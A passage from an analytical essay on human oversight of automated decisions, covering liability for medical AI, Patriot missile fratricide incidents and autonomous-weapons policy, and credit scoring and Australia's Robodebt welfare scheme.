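Moving liability to the maker, as with IDx-DR, avoids that gap. The maker can find and correct an error that affects thousands of patients, while a doctor sees only her own. This is straightforward when the software decides alone. When it only advises, the maker can argue that the doctor made the decision, and a company that paid for every bad outcome would have reason to make its system so cautious that it flagged nearly everything. A small company might also be unable to pay.

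Hospitals could share the liability, since they choose the system, set the pace of work and decide whether a doctor has time to disagree. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) advised hospitals to negotiate contracts in which AI vendors bear an appropriate part of the risk. Large hospital systems may manage this, but a rural clinic will probably have to accept the vendor's terms. The law could reasonably hold the maker liable for errors the doctor had no fair chance of catching, and the hospital liable if it gave her too little time to check. The doctor would still be liable for ignoring an error she could see. Courts could apply such a rule only if hospitals recorded what the AI recommended, what the doctor saw, and how long she had to decide.

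## Weapons that can fire without a further human decision

Armed forces let machines fire by themselves in air defence decades ago because a crew defending a ship or a base against a missile may have less than a minute to act. A doctor who doubts an AI system's advice can often order another test, but the missile may hit the crew while they wait for better information. In most other kinds of combat, people kept the decision to fire.

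A ship has little time to stop a low-flying missile. By a rough calculation, a radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying 5 metres above it from about 28 kilometres away, beyond which the curve of the Earth hides the missile. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds. At three times that speed, it takes about 30. A last-defence gun with a range of 2 kilometres has less than seven seconds to stop the slower missile and about two to stop the faster one. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can therefore find, track and shoot at a missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic.

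The US Army's Patriot system defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them by their flight path and other characteristics. In manual mode, the software recommends targets and an operator must give the command to fire, which is prior approval. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at anything that meets its criteria for a threat unless an operator stops it, which is live supervision. In both modes, the crew sits in a closed cabin and sees symbols on a screen.

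### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal, so the Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them.

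The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Patriot also took into account that the aircraft had not identified itself. Military aircraft carry a device, called *identification friend or foe*, that answers a coded radio query. The Tornado's device had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that might trigger no warning in the cockpit. The battery's encrypted query was working, but the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. (Those codes would have helped only if the fault had left the simpler reply working.)

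The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction, including the missile's flight. The US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and knew little about other traffic in the area. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

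A person therefore approved this shot, but this did not prevent the mistake. No rule required the crew to fire, but their training and the short time limit meant they were almost required to defer to the software. They also had almost nothing to check it against.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed device in the British aircraft. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, communications and codes. A 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database called the crew inexperienced, while the inquiry considered them fully trained. Both may be right,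 since the crew had been trained for a different problem from the one they faced.

The crew did not become a moral crumple zone, and it seems fair that they were not punished. But finding that they followed procedure does not settle who should be responsible for the procedure, and neither inquiry assigned that responsibility to anyone in its published findings.

### The F/A-18

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning from a mission over Iraq in an F/A-18. Central Command's inquiry found that the Patriot system had misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The screens showed an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired two missiles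 once the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

An Iraqi short-range missile would have needed only a few minutes to reach its target, so the crew could not have deliberated for long. In principle they were supervising the system live and could have stopped it, but the officer who gave the order seems to have thought she was only preparing to fire. No one appears to have been punished in this case either.

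In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot had engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and had almost certainly succeeded each time. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the same skies. Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and its crews were trained to trust the software. The board thought this approach suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a war in which nearly everything overhead was friendly. It recommended giving the operators more involvement and control.

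Those two figures show how a very accurate classifier can still be dangerous. Suppose the software mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a ballistic missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would give about four false warnings in addition to those for the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its warnings would be about friendly aircraft.

Whether a crew should fire also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *q* be the probability that the warning is real, *H* the harm if a real missile gets through, and *F* the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. If the crew must decide now, firing does less expected harm when:

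q × H > (1 − q) × F, or q > F ÷ (F + H)

If a real missile would kill ten soldiers and a friendly aircraft carries two people, the crew should fire when q is above 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. In the invented example q is about 69%, so trusting the software is reasonable even though doing so will sometimes kill friendly aircrew. In the Tornado case, nearly every warning of an anti-radiation missile was bound to be false, because aircraft usually launch these missiles and Iraq's air force did not fly during the war. The crew could not have been sure of this on the third night, but the people who wrote the criteria and the rules of engagement could have required stronger evidence for firing at that kind of target. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting, which would probably have saved the Tornado.

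### Petrov's refusal

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, faced a false warning with much higher stakes on 26 September 1983. He was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov's job was to pass such warnings up the chain of command, but he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

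In interviews years later, he said he had expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Colleagues who watched the satellites' images could see no missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing, although any missiles would still have been out of their range. No rule limited how long he could think, but an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so each minute he took left the leadership less time to respond. By his own account, he decided within about five minutes and thought the odds of a real attack or a false alarm were roughly even.

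Petrov had advantages over the Patriot crew. He had minutes to decide rather than one minute, he knew the system's weaknesses, and he had evidence from outside the computer. The relative harm of the two possible mistakes was also reversed. If he wrongly dismissed a real attack, the Soviet leadership would lose some warning time before the radars confirmed it, whereas endorsing a false one might help to start a nuclear war. If the second mistake were 100 times as bad, then by the formula above he should have reported an attack only if he was at least 99% sure, so even odds were a good reason not to report one.

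Petrov's one correct refusal does not prove that a human should always be able to overrule the machine, though people often cite it as proof. No real nuclear attack has ever set off a missile-warning system, so an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would have as good a record as Petrov's. He is famous because he was right, but the Tupolev's crew over Überlingen also rejected a machine's instruction and were wrong. Petrov also could not launch anything himself, and we can't know what his superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as real.

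Petrov's case supports a narrower rule. When acting on a false alarm would be catastrophic and waiting would do little harm, a person with independent evidence should have to agree before anyone acts. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook, which could discourage the next officer from questioning an alarm.

### What the US directive requires

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so it covers a Patriot battery in automatic mode.

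Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve each shot. A commander might satisfy it by deciding where to place a weapon, what it may attack and for how long. This standard is much weaker than the "meaningful human control" that many campaigners want.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The reviewers include under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon official in 2023 as saying the directive sets requirements but doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

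One exemption from the senior review covers supervised systems that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. It applies only to systems that target objects, such as missiles, not people. The exemption makes sense for a gun like Phalanx, whose operating limits are narrow. But the two Patriot shootings involved this kind of defence, and the limit to objects doesn't protect people in an aircraft that the software mistakes for a missile. Exempt systems still need testing and legal review, so the tests ought to include plenty of friendly aircraft, some with faulty identification devices.

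The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the revision left the directive's core unchanged, and Breaking Defense reported that it added a flowchart for officials and a working group but no major new limits. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

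### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on how American forces choose what to attack. It did not release the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it and described it in June, in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which a person starts each action, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then supervise actions as they happen instead of approving them beforehand. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI might force the United States to adopt completely autonomous systems.

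The same document warns commanders not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It also holds commanders responsible for the effects of their operations and for complying with the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not necessarily contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. But the official did not define a "critical" decision or say whether the person in the loop approves an attack or only watches it. The statement also seems to leave out older automatic weapons such as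 Phalanx, perhaps because the Pentagon does not count them as AI.

The Pentagon is preparing for more autonomy and plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command partly ready by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It also retaliated against the AI company Anthropic, one of its suppliers, after the company refused to remove contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic's chief executive argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons.

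### Speed, jamming and escalation

Supporters' first argument for wider autonomy is speed. If an enemy sends 200 drones at once, they say, people cannot approve 200 separate shots, and a force that insists on it will lose. This is hard to dispute for defence against weapons already in flight. It is much less persuasive for a planned strike on a building, where there is usually time for human review. Supporters reply that the difference between defence and attack is shrinking, because a missile launcher may fire and drive away before a person can review the target.

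Speed is also the main reason to fear escalation. If two countries' automatic systems face each other, a false alarm could cause one to fire, the other could fire back, and the exchange could grow before anyone understood the cause. Requiring a person to approve each shot slows this down. However, a country that thinks its defences are too slow might strike first in a crisis, and reliable automatic defences could reduce that temptation. The danger of escalation seems greatest where a machine's mistake would look to the other side like a deliberate attack, so a system that shoots down missiles near its own ship is safer than one that fires back at the launch site.

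A second argument for autonomy is that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, which makes a drone useless if it needs permission for its last move. In Ukraine, both sides have used software that guides a drone through its final approach after the link fails. Usually a person has already chosen the target, and the software only follows it. Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept this and still object to a drone that loses contact and picks a new target for itself. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 made a similar distinction for weapons designed to attack only targets chosen by a person. Supporters of autonomy answer that a drone limited to targets already chosen can't attack anything its operator did not see before the jamming began. This is a real military disadvantage, and an army could reduce it by letting the drone search a small area for a short time for a type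 of target that civilians do not use, such as a tank.

### Human error, law and dignity

People also make mistakes in war. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system correctly showed it climbing. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because they do not panic or seek revenge, and do not need to shoot first to protect themselves.

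The Vincennes case is good evidence that people misread correct data under stress, but weaker evidence that software should decide, because warning the crew that the data contradicted their belief might have been enough to prevent the mistake. Some targeting experts quoted in Bloomberg's report want AI to do similar checks, such as comparing a target with public maps and referring anomalies to a person. Software also makes errors, and an enemy will look for ways to cause them. No armed force has published a comparison with human performance like Waymo's for driverless cars, so the claim that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians is still unproven.

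The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to take precautions, and to refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Advocates of a required human decision argue that only a person can judge this last point, because harm and advantage can't be measured in the same unit and both depend on the situation. The best reply is that a commander can make the judgment before activating the weapon. This works if little changes between activation and attack, so it is convincing for a gun that guards a warship against missiles for an hour but not for a drone that searches a town for a week. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, makes the related point that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not, according to the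 Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Another objection is that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, because when a machine kills someone for matching a profile, nobody has considered whether that particular person should die. Supporters of autonomy answer that an artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider its victims individually either, and that most people would care more about surviving than about who decided. These are good points, and if autonomous weapons killed far fewer civilians, dignity would be a weak reason to forbid them all. But the objection is still fairly strong for weapons that target people by type, though it barely applies to weapons that shoot down missiles.

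*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), a report on the UN talks, states the problem in its title. American doctrine holds the commander responsible. That is fair if the commander knew what the weapon might do and could limit it, but much less fair if neither she nor its makers could have predicted its behaviour. Requiring a human decision does not solve the problem by itself. A soldier fired at the Tornado, and nobody was disciplined. In another case, the soldier who fired could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure he had little control over. Accountability should start with whoever set the criteria and chose the operating limits, and with the commander who turned the weapon on.

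These arguments support automatic fire at incoming missiles, with operating limits that keep friendly and civilian aircraft safe. They also support requiring human approval before attacks on people and planned strikes, where there is usually time for somebody to check. The hardest cases are mobile targets under heavy jamming. In those cases, those who want to remove human approval should bear the burden of proof, because the people an error would endanger have not agreed to the risk.

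### Where the UN talks stand

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before a review conference in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations.

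The proposal failed, and on 21 November the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. According to Stanciuc's report, Russia was the country that blocked formal negotiations. A single country can do this because the convention works by consensus.

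Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. These rules would probably still allow systems like Phalanx and Patriot. On 24 November the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued for human control at the UN Security Council, where Russia and the United States both have a veto.

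Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Governments also worked outside the convention in 1997, when they agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would bind many countries that might buy such weapons, but few of those leading their development.

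## Credit and welfare decisions that people sign but computers make

A bank employee can sign a refusal that a credit score has already determined, and a welfare office can send out a debt notice that none of its staff has read. Human review ought to work better here than in air defence, because a bank or welfare office can usually take days over a decision, while a Patriot crew may have a minute to question the computer's output. A person whom the bank or welfare office turns down can also often appeal.

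Computers can also contribute to a decision without making it. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists several ways, including recommending a decision, guiding an official through the relevant law, and establishing some of the facts. In each case, the official who signs the decision may depend on the computer. If the software miscalculates someone's income, an official who applies the law correctly to that figure will still reach the wrong result.

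### When a signature counts as a human decision

European law has had to define which decisions count as fully automated because it applies different rules to them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

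European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that an organisation can't escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that the lenders, its customers, made the decisions.

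That last point could have left OQ unable to get an explanation from anyone. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not explain it because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it. The court thought this reading would let companies circumvent Article 22. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the three exceptions, and the court left the German court to decide whether German law provides a valid one.

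As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling rests on the German court's factual finding that too low a score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. If lenders gave a score little weight compared with payslips and savings, it might not count as a decision.

The judgment's reasoning seems to apply to a bank employee who signs refusals, although the case did not concern one. If she rejects nearly everyone below a certain score, her signature hardly shows that the bank made a separate human decision. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and even a careful employee would often agree with an accurate score. A bank that wants to show that its staff decide for themselves will need evidence of how they reach their decisions as well as how often they depart from the score.

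### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for the Australian government's 2015 to 2019 scheme to recover welfare overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined how it worked, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's data often showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, sometimes a year. When that total didn't match what the person had declared, and she didn't explain the difference, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights and recalculated her benefit from that average.

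Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. A woman earns A$1,400 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. Then she loses her job, correctly declares no income, and receives the full benefit for the other 13. Her employer reports A$18,200 for the year.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
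| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,400 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$700 | A$700 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit based on averaged income | not claimed | A$325 |

The system concludes that she received A$275 too much in each of the last 13 fortnights:

13 × 0.5 × (A$700 − A$150) = A$3,575

She owes nothing, but she receives a demand for A$3,575, and the scheme could add a 10% penalty. If the employer had reported that she worked only half the year, averaging over that half would have given the correct A$1,400 and no debt.

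Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. If a man on the benefit all year earns A$3,900 in one fortnight and does not declare it, his average is A$150 a fortnight and the system finds no debt, although he was not entitled to the A$600 benefit he was paid that fortnight. The method is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

The department that ran the scheme had evidence of this before the scheme started. A summary of the inquiry's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. The summary does not give the size of the differences, and some may have been small. The same year, lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

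### What checking the scheme removed

Before Robodebt, the department already averaged income and compared its records with tax data, but it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked their employers for detailed pay records. They used averaging in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that it matched what she had earned.

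Under Robodebt, the mismatch became enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. The department also deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

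In effect, recipients had to check the debts themselves, and they were badly placed to do so. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months. Letters went to old addresses, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Some recipients logged on and confirmed their total income for the year, which was correct, without any warning that the system would then average it and charge them. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

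The inquiry called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Losing the investigations that staff used to do was a key factor, but simply putting an employee back would not have been enough, because an employee required to follow a wrong formula produces the same wrong debt as a computer. In 2015 the department ran a version of the scheme in which staff carried out the process by hand, and they too relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond.

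But speed mattered a great deal. From September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, which was as many files as its staff had previously reviewed in a year. Some people first heard of a debt from a debt collector. By early 2017 newspapers were reporting demonstrably wrong debts, families in distress and a young man's suicide.

The government stopped raising debts from averaged tax data alone in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared that such data could not establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Ministers had expected the scheme to save more than A$1 billion, but it cost A$565 million overall, according to the inquiry's figure cited in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

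### Who was found responsible

The inquiry blamed senior officials and ministers. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and claimed that the way the government assessed income would not change. The inquiry found that one senior official had set out to mislead Cabinet and that another had known the proposal was misleading. Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the idea and later became prime minister, told the inquiry that officials had described averaging to him as established practice. The inquiry rejected this evidence as "untrue", the Goulburn Post reported. Morrison rejected the criticism.

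A separate investigation in 2024 found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct, but named only two, both former heads of the department. According to SBS, Kathryn Campbell had committed 12 breaches and Renée Leon 13. The government's response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, assigned ultimate responsibility to former ministers, although a government has an interest in blaming its political opponents.

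The inquiry also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported that the commission at first declined to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. The commission later reconsidered and published a 445-page report. Independent Australia's opinion piece *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* complains that the report, as the press described it, all but exonerated Morrison and Campbell. The two official inquiries therefore seem to have reached quite different views of the same people.

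Robodebt does not fit the idea of a moral crumple zone very well, because the officials named in public ran the department, not the staff who answered the phones. But nobody was held responsible until years after the letters went out, and in the meantime the recipients bore the consequences of the errors.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act will require

The GDPR applies to the use of personal data. The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that authorities use to decide who may receive public benefits. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to:

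- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

For credit and welfare decisions, the power to reverse what the computer decides matters more than the power to stop it. A robot is usually safe once stopped, but applicants go without money if their benefit applications are stopped.

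Article 14 mostly describes what the system's design must make possible. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. Htin criticises such laws for requiring a person to be present without ensuring that they can oversee the system. This is a little harsh on the AI Act, which does mention capability, but a bank could meet much of the wording by giving staff a training course and an override button, even if they had no time to use the button.

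These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring, public benefits and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

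A European system like Robodebt might fall outside Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers even simple automated processing.

### Three ways to put a person in the process

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to separate several things "effective" oversight could mean. It treats the whole process as a program that can pause to consult a person, who serves as an *oracle*, the theory's term for an outside source of answers. The important factors are how often the program consults the person and whether their answers can change the result.

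In *trivial monitoring*, the person can stop the process or let it finish, but cannot otherwise change the outcome. In an *endpoint action*, the machine prompts her once, at the end of its work, and her answer is the final result. In an *involved interaction*, it prompts her repeatedly, and each answer can affect what it does next. A navigation system could work in any of these three ways, by offering a driver one route to accept or reject, offering several to choose from, or planning the journey with her step by step.

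The table applies these to a welfare office.

| | Trivial monitoring | Endpoint action | Involved interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the official does | Approves or blocks a finished debt notice | Sees the file and the calculation, then sets the amount | Answers questions as the case develops, such as whether the work was seasonal |
| What she can prevent | A notice that is obviously wrong | An error that the file reveals | A false assumption early in the calculation |
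| What may still go wrong | She gets tired, defers, or lacks the courage to stop the process | The file omits a fact or the display is confusing, and nobody checks her one judgment | She tires of the questions, or her answers hardly affect the result |

This classification differs from the distinction between prior approval, live supervision and later review, which concerns when a person can act. An official who must approve every notice before it is sent is still doing trivial monitoring if she can only say yes or no. The power to say no may be enough to prevent a false debt, because she can stop the notice, but it can't correct a wrongly refused loan, because blocking the refusal does not grant the loan.

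An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes a current Australian programme in which people can ask a department or a tribunal to review a decision. The reviewer can only order a new assessment, after which the system decides again. If the error is in the system's rules, the second decision may well be the same as the first.

Asking an official questions along the way can be more practical than asking for a single choice at the end. In theory, the single choice could often replace the questions, since 20 yes-or-no questions amount to one choice from 2²⁰ options, but no official can read a list of 1,048,576 items. The questions also show the official part of how the machine reached its result, which helps them notice a bad step.

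Chiodo and colleagues think the law should require at least some of this repeated questioning. They suggest it could have kept SCHUFA's score from becoming the decision in practice. That is plausible but untested, because their argument is theoretical and they did not compare how well people review under the three designs. They acknowledge that asking many questions can look like engagement while changing very little. Robodebt is a cautionary example. The system asked recipients to confirm their income, and their honest answers led to false debts because they didn't know how the system would use those answers.

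Involving an official throughout a decision also makes it harder to hold her accountable. Her contribution is fairly clear when she makes one choice at the end, but after 20 exchanges with a machine, it may be hard to tell which answer or calculation caused an error. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. It seems manageable for simple software, because an investigator could rerun the case with one answer changed to see whether the result differs. This would be much harder with a system that adapts to its user.

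None of the three designs prevents an error that the person isn't allowed to question. If the official may correct the income figures but may not question the use of averaging, she can spend an hour on each case and still issue unlawful debts.

### Whether oversight rules protect people or the system

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, for reasons that include automation bias. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty or controversial systems look safe enough to adopt. When such a system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

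The evidence on automation bias, including among experienced clinicians, supports the first point, but less completely than Green's conclusion suggests, because people with help from a machine often do better than people without it. On the second point, Htin describes social workers who use predictive software. They face blame for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, but they also face blame if they follow it and it discriminates.

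Green wants to replace this reliance on individual employees with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency adopted it.

Robodebt suggests that institutions can also legitimise a flawed system. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that the system's debts were accurate given the available information and that its rules reflected the law. The department had contributed a good deal to his report, which ministers cited for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. Although he was supposed to be independent, he relied too much on what the department told him, as an employee may rely too much on a computer.

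The best reply to Green is that reviewers do protect people when they have time, information and authority. Before Robodebt, staff who checked files and called employers could find out what a person had earned in each fortnight. During the scheme, some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to government decisions, set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. Abolishing human review because it often fails would have denied the people who brought those appeals this remedy.

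But these appeals gave limited protection because each one corrected only a single debt. The department carried out the tribunal's orders in those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The decisions at that level were unpublished, so other recipients could not easily use them.

Careful review also takes a lot of staff time. The government planned 866,857 checks for the scheme's first three financial years, which would have taken staff about 43 years at the old pace of 20,000 a year. Doing fewer checks would have been better than automating them. The inquiry thought the files staff had already reviewed probably contained most of the money, and it questioned how many of the smaller debts were worth the cost of recovering.

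Green is right that an agency should not be able to justify a bad system by adding a reviewer. The agency should first show that the system's method is lawful and accurate enough for its purpose. If it is, a well-equipped reviewer is worth having for the unusual cases that any general method gets wrong.

### How to tell whether a review is real

As in Utah's prescription pilot, a high rate of agreement between people and software proves little by itself. If staff accept 98% of a system's recommendations, the system might be right 98% of the time with staff catching every error, or it might be wrong 12% of the time with staff missing most of the errors.

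An agency can test how much a system's recommendations influence its staff by giving a sample of the same files to other reviewers without the recommendations. If these reviewers reach the system's result in only 88% of cases, the recommendation is probably changing the outcome in about one case in ten. This need not be bad, because the recommendation may have helped staff notice something. To find out, someone has to check the disputed cases against independent evidence, such as payslips.

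A more direct test is for the agency to mix files with known mistakes into the ordinary work, without telling staff which they are or issuing the decisions made on them. If staff catch 45 out of 50, their true detection rate is probably between about 78% and 97%. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If only 2% of files contain errors, the agency would have to spread 50 planted ones over 2,500 files, which is a lot of work for a small office but not for a national welfare agency.

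Some evidence of whether staff really review a computer's decisions requires no experiment. An employee who decides 120 cases in a six-hour day has three minutes for each, so she can't be reviewing them all if reading a file properly takes 15. The agency's software can record which documents she opened. The agency's rules determine whether she can substitute her own decision or only send the case back, and whether she needs a manager's permission to disagree but not to agree. What happened to staff who often overruled the system also matters, because the power to overrule it offers little protection if using that power harms their careers.

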